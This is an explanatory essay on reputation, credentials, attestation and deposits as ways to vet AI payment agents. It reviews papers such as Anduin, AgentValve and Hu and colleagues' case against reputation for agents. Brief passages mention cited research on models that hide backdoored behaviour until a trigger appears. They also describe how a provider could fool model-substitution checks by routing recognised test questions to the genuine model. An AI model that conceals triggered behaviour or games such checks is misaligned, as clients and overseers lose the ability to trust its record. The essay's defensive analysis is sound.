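The median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments, so there was little to steal, but that was still 259 times the cost of a false rating. The researchers did not study whether any client relied on these scores or lost money as a result. They recommend fixed scales, medians or trimmed means, proof of payment, and limits on how much one funder's accounts can affect a score.

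### Ratings based on payments

Payments are harder to fake than opinions if the money goes to somebody else. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates providers using payment data rather than reviews. The data cover 66 million payments made between March and August 2026 through x402, a payment system for software agents. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. All four authors worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of the payments.

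Anduin starts from the providers a buyer already pays, finds other buyers who pay them, and rates the new providers that these other buyers have paid. Each payment relationship works like a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. In the strictest version, a new provider's rating is the maximum flow, which is the most that could pass from the buyer to that provider without exceeding any pipe's capacity.

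Suppose the company has paid $4 to provider P. Buyer X has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new provider, Q, and buyer Y has paid $1 to each provider. The maximum flow from the company to Q is 4, because the company has spent only $4. A looser version counts that $4 separately for each of the other buyers, so X can carry 4 and Y can carry 1, which gives Q a rating of 5. The "amplified" version doubles the $4 to $8, because two buyers link P to Q, and lets X and Y share the total. X can carry all of it, so Q's rating is 8.

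Suppose a thief owns Q and invents a buyer, Z. Payments from Z to Q cost only the transaction fees, because the thief gets the rest back. But Z also has to pay P to be connected to the company, and the thief can't recover that money. Ramji and colleagues prove that in all three versions, no number of invented buyers can raise Q's rating above the amount the thief has paid to honest providers.

The proof assumes that the thief controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest buyer has paid the thief. It therefore does not cover a provider that attracts real customers with good service and later cheats them.

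Ramji and colleagues tested how often each method gave the top rank to the new provider that a buyer paid next. They also tested how much an attacker would have to spend to rank first for every buyer in the test. Those buyers had spent a total of $41,331 over 90 days.

| Method | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of reaching first place for all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
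| Number of buyers who share a provider with this one | 23.2% | $358 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Amplified flow has the best combination of accuracy and resistance to attack, with an attack cost equal to 20% of the buyers' spending. Strict maximum flow produced ties between candidates for 78% of buyers. But the 20% is an average for an attack on all buyers. An attacker could reach first place for the largest buyer alone for $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. Reaching the top 25 for all buyers would cost only $554, and a place in the top 25 might be enough if clients choose from a long list.

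The accuracy figures measure how well a method predicts buyers' choices, not whether those choices are good. If many buyers pay a poor provider because its name is familiar, a method will score well by recommending that provider.

For 90.7% of the buyers tested, the next provider was among the candidates. However, only 813 of 136,646 buyers could be tested, because most did not buy again within 30 days or did not try an established provider that was new to them. Buyers with no past payments get no ratings, and a new provider has no rating until a connected buyer pays it.

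### Limiting the loss

A reputation system can also limit how much a client can lose if the score is wrong. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), each agent gives others a limited amount of trust, measured in money. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the payer to the provider, and it ties up that trust until the payer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback releases the trust, while bad feedback destroys it.

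If honest agents have given dishonest agents two links of 10 euros each, the honest agents can lose at most 20 euros. False identities don't raise this limit, because every payment to them still has to pass through one of the two links. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit.

The limit rises as dishonest agents earn more trust. Good feedback on a payment of 50 euros adds 50 euros of direct trust from the payer to the provider, so a dishonest provider can still build up trust over time before stealing. But it can't turn a few good ratings into unlimited payments, as it could if clients trusted anyone with a score above 90.

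A malicious buyer could also destroy trust between honest agents by giving bad feedback. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping the number of links a payment can use. With a maximum of four links, each euro that dishonest agents pay to honest ones can destroy at most three euros of trust between honest agents.

A new provider that pays a non-refundable fee of 10 euros gets 10 euros of initial trust from one of the system's chosen founding members. Approving a typical payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which is more than the median payment in Anduin's data but negligible for a transfer of 40,000 euros.

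### Do models leave out the bad news?

When agents exchange written reports instead of numbers, a score also depends on what they choose to pass on. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents played three games in which each could gain by exploiting the others. Cooperation collapsed without a reputation system, but survived when the agents could rate each other, gossip about absent agents and drop partners with bad reputations. Unlike people, the agents preferred to share positive gossip.

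This experiment doesn't establish that language models systematically give praise too much weight when they combine feedback, although Reid and colleagues cite it for that claim. Ren and colleagues observed what agents chose to tell each other, not how a model summarised a fixed set of reviews. The gossip may also have been positive partly because most agents were cooperating, which left more to praise. Reid and colleagues conclude that platforms should reward negative reports, which is still a sensible recommendation.

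To test this directly, an auditor would have a model summarize 20 reviews of a payment agent, 15 of them positive and five reporting lost transfers. The auditor would check whether the summary mentions the losses, and whether clients that read it hire the agent more often than clients that read all 20 reviews. Even a summary that accurately conveys the general tone of a payment agent's reviews could be harmful if it left out a single report of theft.

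### How group cues return

A reputation system still needs a way to score agents with no ratings, and the provider's average is an obvious starting point. Suppose a system treats each new agent as if it already had ten ratings at its provider's average, which is 4.8 stars for the known provider and 3.5 for the unknown one. If an agent from each provider then receives ten five-star ratings, their scores are 4.9 and 4.25. The gap comes entirely from the providers' averages, as in the Beta example, but a client that sees only the two scores may mistake it for a difference in performance. Starting every new agent at the lowest score would treat providers equally, but the system would still be judging agents by a group label, in this case "new".

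Group cues also return when someone chooses whose judgement counts. In the EigenTrust example with honest ratings, reserving trust for A lowered the scores of B and C even though nobody's conduct had changed. If all of AgentValve's founding members are large companies from one country, agents that those companies and their partners rarely hire will receive little trust. Anduin has no founding members and starts from providers the buyer has already chosen, so a company that chose them for their familiar names will mostly get recommendations from buyers with similar habits. For buyers with no history, Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with a curated list, so the curator's preferences determine who gets the first jobs.

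Ratings can be biased too. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model rated feedback written for students. Compared with human raters, it gave higher scores to feedback it had generated itself and lower scores to feedback from teaching assistants. If clients rate agents in a similar way, the bias becomes part of the agents' track records.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of one star, the random error in an average of 400 independent ratings is about 0.05 stars. But if all 400 clients run on the same model, and that model takes off 0.3 stars for an unfamiliar name, the average will be 0.3 stars too low. A client that ignores names and relies only on scores would still be influenced by the name, because the scores already include that bias.

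An auditor can look for this bias by applying the relabelling test to clients' ratings of completed transfers. A marketplace could avoid much of the problem for payment agents by recording facts, such as whether the right amount reached the right account on time, instead of asking clients how satisfied they were.

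## What can a record or credential vouch for when an agent's parts can be replaced?

Suppose a payment agent from the unknown provider has made 1,000 transfers for various clients without a mistake. The provider then switches it to a cheaper model that succeeds only 85% of the time, but the agent keeps its name, card and perfect record.

A client that started from Beta(4,1), as in the earlier example, now expects a success rate of 99.9%, but with 10 euros to gain and 90 to lose, each transfer loses 5 euros on average. The 1,000 old successes slow the score's fall, so it takes about 2,000 more transfers to drop below the threshold of 0.9, and by then clients have lost about 10,000 euros. A score based only on the last 100 jobs would cross the threshold after about 67 transfers and a loss of about 335 euros. But it would be noisier. The score of an agent with a steady success rate of 0.95 would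 fall below 0.9 about 1% of the time through bad luck.

Even if the client learns of the switch at once, the old record tells it something. Suppose one in ten of this provider's past updates did harm, cutting the success rate to 0.6, while the rest made no difference. Before seeing any new results, the client should expect a success rate of

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.96.

If one in three past updates did harm, the estimate is 0.87, below the threshold. Whether the same 1,000 transfers justify hiring the agent therefore depends on how well the provider chooses new parts.

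### The case against reputation for agents

Hu and colleagues go much further and call reputation "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents. They argue that a reputation has to punish misconduct as well as inform strangers, and they list eight conditions it needs. In their view, agents' replaceable parts, changeable personas, detachable memory and ease of copying break these conditions.

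| Condition | What it means for a payment agent | Features said to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The client gets the agent that earned the record | Replaceable parts, cheap copies |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, cheap copies |
| Continuity of behaviour | Past transfers predict future ones | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
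| Repeated dealings | The same agent comes back for more work | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Observability | What others see is typical of what it does | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | The agent and its clients both retain what happened | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
| Sensitivity to penalties | A bad rating hurts and changes its conduct | Detachable memory, cheap copies |
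| Social learning | Other agents learn from its punishment | Detachable memory, cheap copies |

An operator can replace an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory separately, and one name may cover a whole team of agents. The persona is just as easy to change, since a new instruction can make a cautious assistant reckless. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona increased a model's toxic output up to sixfold. They also cite research in which models behaved well until a trigger appeared, even after safety training meant to remove the hidden behaviour.

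A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever the agent learns from a penalty is stored in its context or in a database. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which an operator tells an agent that it has been punished. The agent may write a convincing apology, but the lesson is lost when the operator clears the context. Deleting the agent also achieves little, because the operator can start an identical copy within seconds.

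They describe three ways to launder a reputation. An operator can swap the parts behind a well-rated name, or drop a badly rated name and start again under a new one. Someone else can train a model to imitate a trusted agent's answers, then modify it and benefit from the resemblance. Agents also work fast enough to build a record from small transactions in a few hours, then exploit that record in a single large transaction.

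### How well the argument holds up

The argument is much stronger against punishing agents than against predicting what they will do. Engineers keep failure records for pumps even though pumps can't feel shame. Hu and colleagues recognise this kind of reliance on statistical regularities but think silent updates and shifting personas make it unreliable. Those changes do weaken old evidence, but the estimate of 0.96 shows that it can still be strong enough to act on. Copying can even help with prediction. If 1,000 copies run with the same parts and instructions, a client can learn about one of them from the records of the others.

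One of the seven objections they answer is that marketplace reviews work well enough. They reply that manufacturers are liable for defects and that products, unlike agents, don't change after a review. But restaurants change cooks and suppliers without telling anyone, and diners still find reviews useful. Agents can change faster and less visibly, which is a good reason to let their records expire sooner.

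Safer and more stable models won't solve the problem on their own. Hu and colleagues point out that stability belongs to one particular combination of parts, which the operator can still replace. They also doubt that continual learning would help, because an agent that learned from penalties would keep changing in other ways too. That seems right, though a client might accept some unrelated changes in return for an agent that stops repeating its mistakes.

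They answer the objection that human identity is also fluid by pointing out that nobody can copy a person, run the copies in parallel or reset one to an earlier state. This explains why agents can escape a bad reputation so easily, but it doesn't show that their records are useless for predicting what they will do.

The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score, and point out that courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in cases involving the disorder. They answer the objection that this trivialises patients' suffering by saying they compare only the problem of governance. The comparison adds little, because replaceable parts would weaken an agent's record regardless of how courts treated patients.

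The remaining two objections concern companies and operators, and they point to a better place to attach the record.

### A record for the party behind the agent

Companies have reputations even though, like AI agents, they have no bodies. Hu and colleagues reply that these reputations depend on people, since shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. Most agents also have a company behind them, and its people can lose just as much. This is a reason to attach the record to the provider, which persists when the model changes and decides when to change it.

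Suppose a provider runs 20 agents that each earn 1,000 euros a month. Putting a cheaper model in one of them saves 500 euros a month, and clients notice after six months, so the provider saves 3,000 euros. If the switch damages only that agent's reputation and establishing a new name costs 1,000 euros, the provider still gains 2,000 euros. If the record belongs to the company and all 20 agents lose a tenth of their business for a year, the provider loses 24,000 euros in income.

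A provider with a single agent would lose only 1,200 euros in the same way, so it would still profit from the switch. A client therefore has some reason to trust the larger provider more, even if its agents are no better.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator responsible works when the client can identify the operator. They expect this to become harder as agents pass work along longer chains, where the person who gets the blame may have had little control. In the extreme case nobody is responsible, for instance when another agent created the agent or its owner abandoned it. They also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel and others for "algorithmic corporations", run by AI systems but owned by people, so that every agent would have an owner and assets a court could reach.

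A client can deal with the extreme case more simply by refusing to send money through an agent that nobody answers for. For long chains, it can require the first provider to accept liability for everyone it hires. Payment companies already keep a known person in the transaction. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets cardholders authorise an agent's purchases and lets merchants and banks recognise that an agent made them. Agents without owners may therefore spread more slowly in payments than elsewhere.

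A company's name can also change owners. The economist Steven Tadelis showed in *What's in a Name?* (1999) that if clients can't see changes of ownership, firms will trade names with good records, and some of the buyers will be bad firms. If clients believed that only good firms bought such names, they would blame any failure on bad luck, and a bad firm could then profit from buying one. An agent's developer could similarly sell an account with 1,000 clean transfers, and the buyer would need only the passwords and keys.

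A provider's record therefore has to include who owns the provider. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, recommend reassessing trust after a change of owner, new model weights or a security incident, and putting an agent on probation after a major update. This is more useful than the later paper's complete rejection of reputation, because it gives clients a way to handle an old record.

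### Why the provider's label regains its importance

If each update makes an agent's own record less informative, the provider's label matters more. Suppose an agent does ten jobs a month, its provider updates it monthly, and clients halve the weight of all earlier jobs at each update. Even after years of perfect work, the record never counts for more than 20 jobs, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 20.

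With the earlier starting beliefs, clients would then expect a success rate of at most 97.5% from the known provider's agent and at most 96% from the unknown provider's. With updates, the gap between the two never falls below 1.5 percentage points, whereas without them it shrank to 0.1 points after 100 clean jobs.

A client can therefore reasonably rely on a provider's name even when it has the agent's full record. The name is still a rough guide, and it favours established companies, whose new agents benefit from the trust that their older ones earned. A start-up has to prove itself again after every improvement, and might even postpone a security fix to protect its record.

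Clients could reduce this disadvantage by recording how each provider's agents performed before and after past updates. A small provider could then earn a reputation for careful updates, which would still count when it next updated an agent. But clients would have to know when the updates happened, and providers don't always announce them.

### Signatures and credentials

The other guarantees don't depend on a long history, but each proves only a narrow claim. The signature on an agent card, for example, shows only that the key's holder signed the card's text, so it remains valid after the provider replaces the model.

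A live check of the key proves slightly more. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes that the client ask the agent to sign a random number within five minutes. This stops an impostor from reusing an old signature, but a new model with the same key would still pass. The protocol also has a field for the agent's type, such as "claude" or "gpt", but forbids clients from using it for security decisions because nobody has verified it.

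A verifiable credential is a claim digitally signed by its issuer, such as an auditor's statement that an agent passed a security review. The client checks the signature, the expiry date and whether the credential belongs to this agent's key. Hu and Rong point out that an agent that describes itself falsely still can't forge a credential from someone else, but that the credential is only as reliable as its issuer. A credential can also remain valid after the agent's conduct changes. If an auditor issues a 30-day credential and the provider replaces the model two days later, clients can rely on an out-of-date review for four weeks.

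Credentials can also vouch for an agent's skills. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes attaching them to the lists of skills and tools that agents advertise. It also proposes rules that let an agent pass on only part of its authority, and a signed record of what the agent did. With the credentials, a client could see who vouches for a skill, but would still have to judge whether that party tested it properly.

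The main obstacle is that hardly anyone can issue such credentials. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards are mature but no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. They compare this to secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free and automatic service that made web certificates nearly universal. Cancelling a credential is also difficult when no central service keeps track of who might rely on it. Short expiry periods help, but agents that run for months then have to renew their credentials constantly.

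### Attestation and checks on the model

Attestation can show which software is running. A protected part of the computer's processor calculates and signs a fingerprint of the loaded program, and the client compares this with the fingerprint of the approved version. If the provider changes the program, the fingerprints no longer match.

Hu and colleagues would use such evidence for "configuration binding", in which any change to an agent's model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how small a change should count. An agent that remembers its clients would lose its record after every job if changes to memory counted, but if only changes to the model counted, an operator could rewrite the agent's instructions and keep its record.

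Attestation can also miss changes to the model an agent relies on. Many agents send their requests to a model on another company's computers, and that company can update the model while the attested program stays the same. Even a complete attestation doesn't show that the software is good. Hu and Rong note that an agent can prove it correctly followed a harmful policy. In the TrustFork experiments, attesting subagents' identities increased final harm.

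Zhang, Ma and colleagues combine attestation with a record of the responsible party in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026). Their system links the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity on a blockchain, so the operator can't change one without breaking its link to the others. They measured the overhead of verification in a prototype and simulated the reputation system, but haven't tested the whole design in a working market.

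A client can also test a remote model by sending it the same questions as a trusted copy and comparing the answers. Suppose the model a provider claims to run answers "yes" to a certain kind of question 70% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. If the provider substitutes the cheaper model for every request, the client needs about 45 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the provider substitutes it for only a tenth of requests, the share of "yes" answers falls to 68%, and the client needs about 4,200 questions for the same chance.

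The method works less well when the models are similar, and Sun and colleagues found that models from the same family can be hard to tell apart. A provider that recognises the test questions can also send only those to the expensive model. A payment agent's instructions and tools shape its answers too, so the client would need a copy with the same instructions and tools for comparison. A mismatch reveals a change but not whether the new model is worse at payments.

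### Deposits, trials and limits

A deposit changes who pays for a failure. If the client receives D euros from the deposit when a transfer fails, delegation pays when

p > (L − D) / (B + L − D).

If a client has 10 euros to gain and 90 to lose, a deposit of 60 that the client receives on forfeit lowers the client's threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. If the forfeited money goes to someone else, the threshold stays at 0.9, although the deposit may still make the provider more careful.

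Offering a deposit can also be evidence of an agent's quality. If a provider earns 1 euro per transfer after its other costs, it can afford to risk a 60-euro deposit on each one only if it expects more than 98.3% of them to succeed. A weak provider would therefore lose money by copying this offer, although it could copy a strong provider's card for free. The deposit is not good evidence if the provider overrates its own agent or intends to steal more than the deposit.

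Hu and Rong also warn that deposits favour companies with spare money and require a fair way to decide what counts as a failure. Failure is fairly easy to judge for a payment, since bank records show where the money went, but harder for advice. One solution, offered by Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, is for others to repeat the work and back the result with their own deposits.

Paid trials give direct evidence of competence. An agent with a success rate of 0.9 or lower would complete 29 trials in a row less than 5% of the time. A client that sees 29 clean trials can be fairly confident that the agent's success rate is above 0.9, as long as the trials resemble the real work. If the agent's model is then replaced, the client needs another 29 clean trials to be as confident in the new one.

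No number of trials can rule out hidden behaviour. Reid and colleagues explain that one example shows that an agent can do something, but showing that it can't would require testing every situation in which it might. Making trials look like real jobs helps, but the client then has to put real amounts at risk.

A client can limit the damage by restricting an agent's permissions, without having to predict what the agent will do. For example, the client might let an agent prepare a transfer but not send it, or give it access that expires after one payment. If the client caps the possible loss at 10 euros instead of 90, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the unknown provider's agent, with a success rate of 0.80, is worth 6 euros per job.

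The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google, PayPal and others introduced in 2025, builds some of these limits into a signed "mandate" that states what the user has authorised, such as a spending limit or the contents of a shopping basket. Hu and Rong stress that a mandate proves authorisation but not good judgement, so an agent can stay within it and still buy the wrong thing. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, and a fault in the software that enforces them can let the agent exceed them.

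### Draft standards and official work

Fane's protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. Fane's is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. Fane lists three other drafts that are also named "Agent Identity Protocol", so a client can learn very little from a claim to support "AIP".

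The protocol also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1. Signature checks make up 25% of the score, availability 15%, completed actions 15% and ratings from people 2%. An agent that is always online, signs correctly and completes transfers to the wrong accounts could therefore do well on more than half of the score. When an agent's behaviour departs from its usual pattern, the first penalty is 5%. An agent with a score of 0.96 would fall to about 0.91, stay in the top level and still be eligible for financial work. The change in behaviour also triggers a security alert, which can lower the score further, and the identity provider can choose whether to suspend the agent.

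*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), another individual draft, scores an agent's behaviour separately from verifying its identity. An agent in the top identity tier can have a score of 0.30, while one with an unverified company name can have 0.85. Most new agents would start between 0.40 and 0.60 rather than at their provider's average. However, the top tier, which an agent needs for financial transactions, also requires a package format called .nomo. Hood works for the company Nomotic, so clients may question whether that requirement is neutral.

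For actions such as transactions, the draft recommends using a score no more than five minutes old. That age is measured from when the issuer calculated the score, not from when the agent did the work. A score calculated a minute ago would count as fresh even if it were based on 1,000 transfers made before the agent's model was replaced.

Official work is at an earlier stage. From February to April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a project to demonstrate how such identification could work. It has since begun a series of posts on agent identity, and the second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management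 Systems* (2026), appeared in October.

McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, reports that groups including GLEIF and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, are building ways to verify agents and obtain human approval. GLEIF oversees a global system of company identifiers, which would suit clients that want to attach an agent's record to the business behind it.

### Vetting one payment agent

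The company now wants to pay a foreign supplier 40,000 euros through the agent with 1,000 clean transfers. Neither the company nor the provider knows that the new model sometimes drops a digit from long account numbers.

| Guarantee | What the company learns | Does it reveal the new model? | Does it prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed card | The provider's key signed the description | No, unless the provider updated the card | No |
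| Auditor's credential | The agent passed a review before the switch | No | No |
| Attestation | Whether the software matches the approved version | Yes, if it covers the model | Only if the company then refuses the agent |
| Check on the model | Whether answers match those of the named model | Probably, if the switch was complete | Only if the company then refuses the agent |
| Deposit of 36,000 euros | The provider has money at risk | No | No, but the company can recover most of it |
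| 29 paid trials | The agent can handle similar transfers | No | Only if they reveal the fault with long account numbers |
| Restricted permissions | The bank will accept only the supplier's account | No | Yes, the bank rejects the wrong number |

Hu and Rong recommend stronger guarantees as the possible harm grows. A card and credentials would be enough for looking up an exchange rate, while a small reversible payment might need a signed instruction and a small deposit. For a large payment, they would add attestation or another proof, a deposit that matches the worst possible loss, and narrow permissions that expire quickly.

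The company should start with the permissions, because it already has the supplier's account number from the contract. It can give its bank that number and the exact amount, and authorize a single payment. The bank will stop a transfer to any other account, whether the cause is a dropped digit or a thief. This works because the company can specify the correct result in advance. If it hired an agent to find a new supplier, it would have no account number to give the bank and would depend much more on the provider's name and record.
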